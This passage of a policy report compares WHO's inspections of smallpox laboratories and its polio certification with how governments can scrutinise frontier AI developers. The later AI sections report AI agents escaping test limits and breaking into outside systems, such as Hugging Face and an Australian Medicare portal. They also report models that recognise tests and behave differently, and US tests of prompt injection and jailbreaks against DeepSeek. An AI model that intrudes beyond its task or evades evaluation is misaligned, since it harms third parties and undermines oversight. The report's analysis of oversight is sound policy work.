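Both laboratories had agreed beforehand to the inspection protocol, which followed a European standard for managing biological risk, a forerunner of ISO 35001. The European standard covers 16 subjects, including staff training, the inventory of pathogens and the investigation of accidents. The inspectors used it as a list of things to examine and did not assess whether the laboratory conformed to it, so the inspection was not an accreditation. WHO also asks each laboratory to send in an updated self-assessment form before the next visit.

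WHO usually schedules inspections for the annual maintenance period, after staff have shut down and decontaminated the laboratory, according to its *Variola virus repository safety inspections*. Inspectors can then enter areas that are hard to reach while anyone is handling live virus. In Atlanta they first checked the records in detail, since their own safety depended on the decontamination. They spent one full day on the physical facilities: the BSL-4 laboratory, its supporting machinery, the long-term store of virus samples and the isolation hospital where CDC would treat an infected worker. Only two inspectors were allowed into the store.

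The inspectors spent much of the remaining time on documents. Besides hearing presentations from CDC staff, they asked for and read particular records, including risk assessments, training records, committee minutes, the logbooks for the virus stocks, audits by American federal inspectors, and reports of accidents and near misses since the last visit. Foreign governments have never been able to read most of the equivalent records from Wuhan.

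Because the laboratory is empty during an inspection, the inspectors cannot watch anyone work. The previous team had therefore asked CDC to find a way to record its procedures, for example by keeping security-camera footage. In 2017 the inspectors chose a documented transfer of material out of the laboratory, compared the footage with the written instructions and were satisfied. CDC keeps footage only for a set period, so they could not have chosen a transfer from, say, the month after the previous inspection in 2015.

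Two representatives of Vector attended as observers, but had to leave when the inspectors talked among themselves and when the team presented its results to CDC. WHO said it invited them in order to share good practice and to ensure parity and impartiality. The observers could see how searching the questions were and later compare them with those that inspectors asked in Koltsovo. The comparison was easier in the 2019 round because the same international team inspected both sites (WHO, *Smallpox eradication*, 2019).

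On the last day the inspectors discussed their findings with CDC. Inspectors grade each fault priority 1 if an improvement is advisable, priority 2 if the laboratory must fix the problem in good time, and priority 3 if it must act immediately. They also record good practice, such as CDC's electronic inventory of its virus samples. They made no priority 3 findings in 2017 and concluded that the laboratory met international levels of biosafety and biosecurity. WHO asked CDC for an action plan within 30 days of receiving the report. WHO published the report in April 2018, 11 months after the visit.

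### What happened to the faults

The 2017 team reviewed 13 findings from earlier inspections. It closed nine, closed part of another and left three open. One of the nine concerned the coupling that connects an air hose to a worker's protective suit. The coupling had repeatedly caught people's gloves, and the 2015 inspectors had told CDC to consider another design. By 2017 CDC was buying new couplings and had fitted one for the team to examine. In the meantime it had bought gloves that were less likely to get caught.

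The earlier team had also recommended that CDC look for the root cause of every incident, and CDC added this to its standard investigation form. The form alone doesn't show whether CDC investigates well, but the inspectors had read the incident and near-miss reports, so they had some basis for judging.

The third example is less reassuring. The air supply in BSL-4 suits is very noisy, so the 2015 team had asked CDC to explore fitting radios that would let workers talk to each other, including in an emergency. CDC looked but found no system with good enough encryption. Its researchers kept wearing earplugs and seemed content with that, and the inspectors closed the finding. Inspectors can therefore close a finding because they accept an explanation, even if nothing in the laboratory has changed.

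Some of the unresolved faults were fairly basic. Certain back-up filters were still missing from the regular maintenance programme two years after inspectors raised the matter. Trainees had signed and dated their training records, but trainers had not always done so. The team asked for the document validating how the isolation hospital fumigates its patient rooms, but never received it.

WHO published all this about an American laboratory that holds smallpox virus, and no quarrel between governments seems to have followed. Each fault has a grade showing how serious the inspectors considered it, and readers can look for the same fault in the next report, neither of which was true of the leaked cable's remark about technicians in Wuhan. *Smallpox eradication*, a commentary by People's Health Movement, a campaign group that wants the virus destroyed, does cite the inspectors' recommendations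 as evidence that the two laboratories are "not free from risk", which is a fair reading.

### The record since 2009

The table shows every inspection in WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports*, a public list that goes back to 2009. Intervals are rounded to the nearest month.

| Atlanta | Time since previous visit | Koltsovo | Time since previous visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2009 | – | December 2009 | – |
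| May 2012 | 3 years 2 months | October 2012 | 2 years 10 months |
| May 2015 | 3 years | December 2014 | 2 years 2 months |
| May 2017 | 2 years | October 2016 | 1 year 10 months |
| May 2019 | 2 years | February 2019 | 2 years 4 months |
| May 2022 | 3 years | October 2023 | 4 years 8 months |
| May 2024 | 2 years | November 2025 | 2 years 1 month |
| May 2026 | 2 years | – | – |

WHO has often missed the two-year interval. Atlanta went about three years without an inspection on three occasions, and only one of those delays coincided with the pandemic. The longest gap was at Koltsovo and began because of COVID-19. WHO rescheduled that visit for December 2021, then moved it to 2022 to make sure inspectors were available (WHO, 2022). They did not arrive until October 2023. It is unclear why the visit was delayed again, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 probably made it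 harder to arrange.

In September 2019, seven months after the inspectors had left, a gas explosion during repairs at Vector burned a worker. Vector said there was no biological material in the room. That may well be true, but an inspection team could have checked this against maintenance and incident records while they were fresh, and the next team arrived four years later. WHO has no penalty for a late inspection, and apparently no reserve of inspectors for when the usual ones can't travel. In early 2024, members of its Executive Board were still asking WHO to ensure regular inspections.

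WHO gets some information between visits. Each year both laboratories report on their collections to the WHO Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, and they need WHO's approval for every project that uses live virus. In November 2021 Vector reported 120 strains and CDC reported 360 distinct isolates. CDC also told the committee that it had used the virus 28 times under that year's approved projects, mostly to develop antibody treatments. When one of its two storage freezers failed in April 2021, CDC moved the samples to another freezer and informed WHO in writing. It moved them back in August. These are the laboratories' own statements, but the next inspectors can compare them with the logbooks.

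The inspections have also continued despite a severe breakdown in relations. WHO teams went to Koltsovo in 2023 and 2025, while Russia was fighting in Ukraine and accusing the US of running weapons laboratories there. The latest Atlanta inspection began on 27 April 2026, three months after the US withdrawal from WHO took effect. The US government presumably made an exception to its order that CDC staff stop working with WHO. WHO (2026) reported that the Atlanta laboratory still met international standards and needed no immediate corrections, and that WHO had again asked for an action plan.

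Both laboratories have passed every inspection whose result WHO has summarised. UN News' *Safety procedures at Russian smallpox lab satisfy UN health agency*, an undated report on an earlier visit, states that the inspectors approved Vector on the condition that staff strictly apply the existing protocols. This record might mean that two well-funded laboratories are well run, or that WHO is reluctant to fail its hosts. The detail in the 2017 findings suggests that the inspectors are thorough. They have never had to report a problem serious enough to close a laboratory, so it is less certain that they would do so plainly.

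### What the inspectors cannot tell

The hosts know the dates well in advance and could tidy up before the team arrives. But they would struggle to invent two years of consistent maintenance logs and near-miss reports that match what the staff remember, which makes the advance notice less of a problem for judging competence. The inspectors don't see live work, though, so they must judge people's technique from records and a little footage.

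WHO also accepts no liability. It wrote in the 2017 report that the inspection "places no responsibility on the WHO" and that CDC remains responsible for safe work with the virus. Without this disclaimer, WHO could be held responsible for a smallpox outbreak after missing a single fault, and it would probably stop inspecting. But if the inspectors were wrong, a government that relied on the report can hold only the laboratory responsible.

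The inspection teams judge safety and security, not intent. WHO's approval of each research project gives some protection against misuse, but it covers only the projects the laboratories submit. Vector was once part of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of that programme who emigrated to the US, wrote that the Soviet Union had produced smallpox as a weapon while it kept its declared stock at an institute in Moscow. Russia moved the declared stock to Vector in 1994. If Alibek was right, WHO inspectors could have visited the Moscow institute in the 1980s and found everything in order without learning about the weapons.

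The inspectors also cannot find virus that nobody has declared. The forgotten vials discovered on a US government campus in 2014 are a harmless example. Six of the 16 contained live variola virus, including a previously unknown strain. American officials moved them to the Atlanta laboratory for testing and then destroyed them in front of WHO witnesses. By then WHO had been inspecting the Atlanta laboratory for 14 years, but it had no reason to look in another institution's cold store in the same country.

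### Certification of laboratories that keep poliovirus

WHO's members have also accepted international scrutiny, though less strict, of laboratories and vaccine factories that keep poliovirus. Of the three types of wild poliovirus, WHO declared type 2 eradicated in 2015 and type 3 in 2019, while type 1 still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Once a type has disappeared from nature, the places that store it become the most likely source of its return. The Dutch laboratory worker whose infection was detected in sewage in 2022 had caught type 3, three years after WHO declared it eradicated.

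Governments anticipated this, and at the 2007 Assembly that adopted WHA60.1 they also discussed managing the risks to polio eradication. The WHO Regional Office for Europe urged its members to keep preparing under a global plan for containing the virus in laboratories. In 2018, the Assembly asked countries to destroy the stocks they did not need, keep the rest in as few facilities as possible and have those facilities certified. Governments could not gather all the poliovirus at two sites, because manufacturers in several countries grow large amounts of it to make vaccine.

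A facility that wants to keep an eradicated type of poliovirus first applies for a certificate of participation, which records its commitment to the process. Auditors then check the facility against WHO's containment requirements. It can get an interim certificate if it meets most of them and has an acceptable plan for the rest, and a full certificate once it meets them all. An international panel, the Global Commission for the Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication, reviews the applications and must endorse each certificate.

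A national authority in the host country does most of the auditing, so the international panel sees more of the auditors' reports than of the laboratory. The authority may also be close to what it audits. The American one is part of CDC, which keeps poliovirus too. This is still better than a purely national system, because a foreign expert can reject a poor audit, but it would do less to persuade a government that already distrusted the host country's regulators.

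Progress has been slow. In 2020 about 25 countries planned to keep poliovirus in some 70 facilities. By 2023 most of the facilities in the scheme still had only the certificate of participation, which shows only that a facility has promised to contain the virus safely. Upgrading a vaccine plant is expensive, and WHO cannot easily threaten to close one while countries still need the vaccine. WHO also revised its containment requirements in 2022, so facilities had to adapt to a new version before they had met the old one.

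### Why governments agreed

The eradication of smallpox changed what other countries could reasonably ask for. Nobody catches the disease naturally now, so any case would point to a laboratory, a forgotten sample or a deliberate release, and the safest number of stocks is arguably zero. The US and Russia wanted an exception to a policy that most responding governments supported, and they could offer inspections in return. The 1999 committee explicitly linked the two by recommending visits only if the Assembly put off destruction. Vaccine manufacturers are in a similar position with poliovirus, which they want to keep and other countries have agreed to give up.

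The small number of sites also helped. WHO needs only a handful of experts for one week a year to inspect two laboratories, and even then a shortage of inspectors contributed to the long gap at Koltsovo. With 70 polio facilities, WHO had to leave most of the work to national auditors.

The two rival governments probably tolerate foreigners inside a BSL-4 laboratory because the arrangement is symmetrical. The US must allow in Atlanta whatever Russia allows in Koltsovo, under the same protocol and sometimes with the same inspectors. Neither can complain of being singled out, as China did when WHO proposed audits in Wuhan. Each also has something to lose by withdrawing, since that would give the other a good excuse to refuse inspections too.

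All of WHO's members gave the mandate for the inspections, and they did so before any particular accusation. Inspections at Koltsovo are due every two years, so no government has to allege anything to justify a visit. This may be why the inspections could resume in 2023, when almost any new request from a Western government to enter a Russian laboratory would have failed.

A more cynical explanation, which is probably partly true, is that the two countries accept inspections because the inspections are mild. Inspectors have never threatened either laboratory's right to keep the virus, and a clean report helps both governments defend keeping it. Even so, the inspectors have read the near-miss reports and made CDC replace its hose couplings. A stricter scheme that neither country would accept might have achieved less.

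Comparing polio with smallpox roughly indicates which conditions matter most, although these are only two cases. The polio scheme has eradication and a mandate from all members, but it has far more sites and no pair of rivals watching each other, and governments accepted certification with mainly national audits. Ordinary BSL-4 laboratories lack even the first condition. No country needs permission to keep Ebola virus, so other governments have had nothing comparable to offer in exchange for an inspection.

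## What governments can check about foreign AI developers today

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, worry foreign governments for some of the same reasons as BSL-4 laboratories. Most of these companies are in the United States or China, and their mistakes can harm people elsewhere. In 2026, models from four American companies broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. A foreign government can read a developer's safety policies and test the models it releases, but usually needs the company's permission to see how the company works. The main exception is the EU, which has legal powers over models on its market.

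### Standards and published safety policies

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, is the closest counterpart to ISO 35001. An organisation that adopts it must assess the risks of its AI systems, assign responsibilities and keep records. Commercial auditors certify companies against it, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. But the standard is for any organisation that makes or uses AI, including a hospital that buys scheduling software, so a foreign official can't infer from the certificate that a company can confine a powerful model to its test environment.

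The companies' own safety frameworks are more specific. A typical framework names abilities the company considers dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes how the company will test for them and what precautions it will take if a model has them. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish such frameworks, and a California law made them compulsory for the largest developers from January 2026. Anyone abroad can read them. But each company sets its own thresholds, does most of the testing and can revise the text, so a framework is a declaration rather than a standard.

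China has published non-binding guidance too. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, lists loss of human control among the risks. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must first satisfy the internet regulator, whose assessment mainly covers political and other forbidden content. Foreigners can find out which services have passed but not their test results. According to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, from the Chinese news site ifeng, China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Standards of that scope could cover training and internal testing, which outsiders know least about. But as with China's laboratory rules, a foreign reader could not tell from the standards whether anyone followed them.

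Government AI institutes are trying to agree on how to test models. In 2024, ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, formed an international network of these institutes. China is not a member. Members have run the same tests on the same models in joint exercises and found that small differences in set-up change the scores. Common methods would help governments trust each other's results, but the network cannot make a company let anyone in. The UK's AI Security Institute also plans to publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, according to a minister's written answer in Reed and Elmore's *USA* (2026).

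### What companies declare about themselves

Besides their frameworks, the leading American companies publish test results for new models and sometimes reports on the risks of their work. These are more detailed than anything in the yearly BWC declarations. Outsiders can seldom compare them with the companies' internal records, though they can in one case.

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, also read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said it might plausibly have passed 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97. The public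 statement wasn't false, but a foreign official who read only the public version would have underestimated both the speed and the uncertainty.

A company's reasons for a decision are even harder to check from abroad. In November 2026 the British MP David Reed asked whether the foreign secretary had talked to his US counterparts about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, replied that G7 ministers had considered AI safety risks at a recent meeting, but he did not say whether anyone had raised the pause.

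### The EU's legal powers and Britain's voluntary access

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model and its source code. The Act allowed it to use these powers from 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

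OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed the code of practice accompanying the Act, but Meta refused. The signatories also promised to give the Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each of their most powerful models. They may redact these only if their own country's national security laws require it.

No BSL-4 laboratory is under a comparable obligation to a foreign authority. Still, the Commission's powers are mainly over models, and they do not include a right to enter an office in San Francisco and read the incident log. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may have little power over a model that a company uses only internally. It must also keep what it learns confidential, so a government outside the EU gains nothing directly. Chinese developers that offer models in Europe are subject to the same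 rules, but a fine would probably not deter a company that earns little there.

Britain's AI Security Institute instead tests models before release by agreement with the companies, so it depends on their cooperation. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). People in the UK began to fear that only the US government would review frontier models (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

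Later that month the White House asked for American reviewers to see new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute did, "because they're American companies", as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. By then Anthropic had withheld its second model in a month, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). In December Elmore said that the tests were continuing.

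The interruption was short, but it showed that the US government could put itself ahead of even Britain, a close ally with one of the most respected testing institutes in the world. A country that Washington distrusts could hardly expect better treatment. The French scientists who expected to work in Wuhan had the same problem.

Even secure access to a finished model would leave a lot unseen. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, explains why. A company may use a model internally long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the companies,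 and it has an interest in this because it sells such expertise. But WHO's smallpox inspectors also rely heavily on records.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Both companies have since started to carry out these promises, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describe.

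Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. It cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require the removal of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for narrower projects. This section compares METR's terms with those published in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

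| Evaluator and host | Length | What the evaluators may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Internal tools and non-public information, with access like an employee's | Their conclusions, after redactions by Anthropic; they may say that it made redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Models during training, evaluation and internal use, within an agreed scope | Public reports, including an account of the limits on their work |
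| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A few models, at least one of them internal, with selected test results and safety documents | Findings on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions |

Transluce says that its access is not like an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and approves the individual evaluators. Apollo's team may talk freely only with staff whom OpenAI has cleared. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships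 with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

These arrangements give evaluators much more access than the WHO team had in its three and a half hours at the Wuhan institute. The evaluators can check what managers tell them against transcripts and internal documents, and some will be there for months. Their independence is weaker. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. The comparison with banks fails for the same reason, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish or leave.

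Both companies sought considerable control over what evaluators publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*), which is sensible for a security flaw that others could exploit. In November METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR was free to say so and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

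Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on 27 November. Anthropic refused on 4 December, saying that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. It accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). In a reply the same day under the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He pointed out that the need to keep trade secrets out of print doesn't justify withholding them from a committee that can read them in private.

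Anthropic's concern is legitimate because a leak would help rivals build powerful models sooner, which is part of what worries Byrne's committee. Evaluators could also leak information. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in 2026, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. But Anthropic had already shown the evidence to a small American non-profit, so it was willing to trust some outsiders, but not a committee of an allied parliament.

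None of these evaluators answers to a foreign state. Transluce will send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is at least above the managers whose work Transluce is assessing, but a foreign government gets the same redacted report as everyone else. WHO also removes sensitive details from its smallpox reports, but its member states set that rule and its staff receive the originals.

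A government can learn more when the same evaluator works at several companies. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four American developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies approved what the public report disclosed about them. METR plans to repeat the exercise at intervals, like the inspections in Atlanta and Koltsovo, instead of waiting for a new release.

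### American tests of Chinese models

The nearest AI parallel to the 2018 Wuhan cables is a series of reports on Chinese models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. The first major report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, appeared on 30 September 2025. CAISI later evaluated a model from Moonshot, another Chinese company.

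DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run them. CAISI ran three DeepSeek models on its own servers and compared them with four American models on 19 sets of tests. The American models did better on most, especially in software engineering and cyber-security. In one security test, CAISI gave models simulated office tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the material. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents using the American models. When CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.

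CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. The White House had asked for such tests in its AI Action Plan two months earlier. The results may matter to a government choosing software, but they have nothing to do with whether DeepSeek works safely, and including them made it easier to dismiss the whole report as politics. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, encouraged that reading by announcing the results as proof of American dominance and saying that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

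China had already responded to such criticism in February 2025, after Australia and South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government devices. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China never required companies to collect data illegally, and accused governments of politicising trade and technology. He addressed doubts about intent but not the models' safeguards. DeepSeek's researchers, however, published safety tests of R1 in *Nature* two weeks before CAISI's report and acknowledged that such tricks made the model much less safe. Like the scientists in Wuhan, they had disclosed a weakness that a foreign government then held against their country.

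CAISI's evidence is much better than the cable's. Any government with enough computers can download R1-0528 and repeat the tests. DeepSeek could also improve its next model and invite a comparison. But CAISI tested a product, not the organisation that made it. A developer may release an unsafe model because its staff are incompetent or give safety a low priority, and nobody can tell which from the weights. The weights also contain no record of accidents during training, or of models the company has kept for itself.

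China can't easily do the same in return. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and don't offer their services in China, so Chinese testers would have to work remotely and without the companies' consent. Unlike the smallpox inspections, this scrutiny is mostly one-sided. The Chinese companies made the scrutiny possible by being more open with their weights, and they might reconsider that openness if the main result is bad publicity.

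### The break-ins during tests in 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cyber-security tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had broken into another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Meta and Google confirmed the reports.

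The incidents Anthropic described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) were fairly ordinary failures of competence. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected the models to the internet. Similarly, staff at a Beijing laboratory in 2004 worked with SARS virus they wrongly believed was dead. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly too, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

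Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering verdict on its own product, but it was investigating itself and held the logs. Singapore had a panel with a foreign chairman at work a week after its SARS patient tested positive. After the AI break-ins, outside researchers were still working out what such an inquiry would need. On 28 July METR published a note on the questions independent investigators should answer after such an incident and the access they might need. British government testers separately reported a further incident beyond Anthropic's four, which suggests that a foreign institute with access to models can contribute its own evidence.

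Other governments had to rely on what the companies released. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the British government what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*). Later that month Byrne's committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. It said it might ask whether they would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*).

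The EU has the strongest legal right to the records. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the code of practice gives them five days to report a serious cyber-security breach. It is unclear whether this covers a model that escapes its test environment before release. The California law also requires reports, but only to the state's emergency services office, which keeps them confidential. The law defines a reportable incident mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

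Having a victim in its territory gives a government no special right to the developer's logs. It could open a criminal investigation under its own computer-crime laws and ask the US for evidence through a legal assistance treaty, if the two countries have one. That process often takes many months and is better suited to finding a culprit than to learning why a company's precautions failed. A company whose systems were broken into can at least examine them and compare what it finds with the developer's account, whereas people who caught a virus from a laboratory would have little evidence beyond a blood sample.

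## What separates the cases and what AI assurance would need

Some doubts about foreign laboratories faded within months, and others have lasted for years. The table compares seven cases on six features that might explain the difference. "Beforehand" means before the accident or the accusation.

| Case | Agreed standard beforehand | Outside access beforehand | Reciprocity | Speed of disclosure | Scale of harm | Suspicion of weapons work | Lasting dispute |
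|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2003 | Voluntary guidance | None by right | None | Full report 15 days after the positive test | 1 infected | None | No |
| Taipei, 2003 | Voluntary guidance | None by right | None | Day of the diagnosis | 1 infected | Little, though the laboratory was military | No |
| Beijing, 2004 | Voluntary guidance | None by right | None | WHO told a day after the nurse's positive test | 11 infected, 1 death | None | No |
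| Wuhan and COVID-19 | Voluntary guidance | French and American visits, none by right | None | Laboratory records still withheld | Millions of deaths, origin disputed | Some, in both directions | Yes |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | None | None | None | 13 years | At least 68 deaths | Strong and justified | Yes, until 1992 |
| Georgia and Ukraine | Voluntary guidance and BWC declarations | None by right | None | No accident established | None established | Central | Yes |
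| Smallpox laboratories | Agreed inspection protocol | Inspections every few years | Yes | Inspection reports published | None known | Some, from Vector's Soviet past | No |

Differences in safety standards and inspection access don't explain why the SARS accidents ended quietly. Singapore, Taipei and Beijing had the same sort of voluntary guidance as Wuhan, and no foreign inspector had a right to enter their laboratories either.

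The scale of harm and the suspicion of weapons work fit the outcomes better. The three SARS accidents killed one person in total, and weapons hardly came up. Every lasting dispute involved many deaths, an accusation about weapons, or both. A sceptic could fairly conclude that whether governments fight over an accident depends on how serious it is, whatever they have agreed in advance.

The smallpox laboratories are the main evidence against the sceptic. One of them once belonged to the Soviet weapons programme, the host countries are rivals, and an escape could kill a huge number of people, yet neither laboratory has caused a lasting quarrel. They are also the only laboratories in the table with an agreed protocol, regular access and reciprocity. Because these features appear together, nobody can tell which matters most. No known release has tested the arrangement, and that may be the only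 reason there has been no lasting quarrel.

Governments disclosed the SARS accidents quickly, which probably helped keep the reaction calm. But an accident that has infected one person is much easier to admit than one that may have started a pandemic, so the small scale of the accidents may explain both the quick disclosure and the calm reaction.

Seven cases can't prove a cause, since the six features could combine in 64 ways even if each were a simple yes or no. The sample is also skewed because it leaves out any accident that a government successfully hid. The details of each case are more useful than the overall pattern, because they show what the two sides asked for and couldn't get.

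### Whether a BSL-4 inspectorate would have prevented the COVID-19 dispute

Suppose that, before the Wuhan laboratory opened in January 2018, governments had created an international inspectorate to visit every BSL-4 laboratory in the world every two years.

China's best argument for refusing WHO's audits in 2021 was that WHO had singled it out. That argument would not have applied to routine inspections that China had agreed to before anyone suspected it of anything. Refusing one would have broken the agreement, so other governments could have inferred more from a refusal than they can from the real one. The same inspectors would have visited Fort Detrick and read the CDC's 2019 findings, so Chinese officials would have had an answer about why the laboratory closed. The inspectors would also have followed up on the shortage of technicians in Wuhan, and nobody in 2020 would have had to rely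 on a two-year-old cable.

Shi's group did most of its coronavirus work at BSL-2 and BSL-3, so a good report on the BSL-4 building would have been almost irrelevant to the suspicion. It might even have done harm. Chinese officials cited the 2021 joint study as if it had cleared the laboratories, and they would presumably have used a clean inspection report the same way. Critics would have replied, correctly, that the inspectors had not examined the laboratories where most of the work was done. A visit due in 2020 would also have coincided with the pandemic, which disrupted the inspections at Koltsovo. And the governments that made the accusations of March 2020 had failures at home to explain, as they would have had even if an inspectorate had existed.

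A BSL-4 inspectorate would probably not have prevented the dispute. It could have removed Fort Detrick and the leaked cable from the argument, but the main question would have remained. A scheme that tracked dangerous viruses in every laboratory that held them, and kept sealed copies of the inventories abroad, would have had a better chance. If a complete inventory from late 2019 had contained no close relative of the COVID-19 virus, fewer governments would have kept asking for the records. The dispute might have been narrower and shorter, but with millions dead it is hard to believe there would have been none.

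### An AI accident in Australia

In 2026 an American AI developer's accident put a foreign government in a similar position. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked an internal research agent to find how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent struggled to find the published figures. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and took non-public files.

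OpenAI had found the break-in by mid-August, while reviewing old runs after its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, it wrote to Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, at an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

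Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the delay utterly unacceptable but the impact "relatively minor", because the files contained only aggregated statistics (Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026)). In October OpenAI admitted to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026)). New Australian laws from 2027 may require AI companies to report such breaches (The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026)).

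So far the episode looks more like Singapore in 2003 than Wuhan, because the harm was small, the countries are allies and the company admitted what had happened. If a Chinese company's agent had done the same thing in a hospital, Australians would have found 83 days of silence much harder to excuse.

### What the contrasts imply for AI

Developers should make records, and give an outsider proof of them, before anything goes wrong. The part of the RaTG13 sequence that the Wuhan institute published in 2016 is still useful evidence, but the institute's 2019 notebooks, which never left China, would now convince few people. An AI developer can provide proof without revealing secrets by computing a cryptographic hash of each day's logs and sending only the hash abroad. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. In practice, nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash,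 but changing a single letter of the file produces a hash that doesn't match the original.

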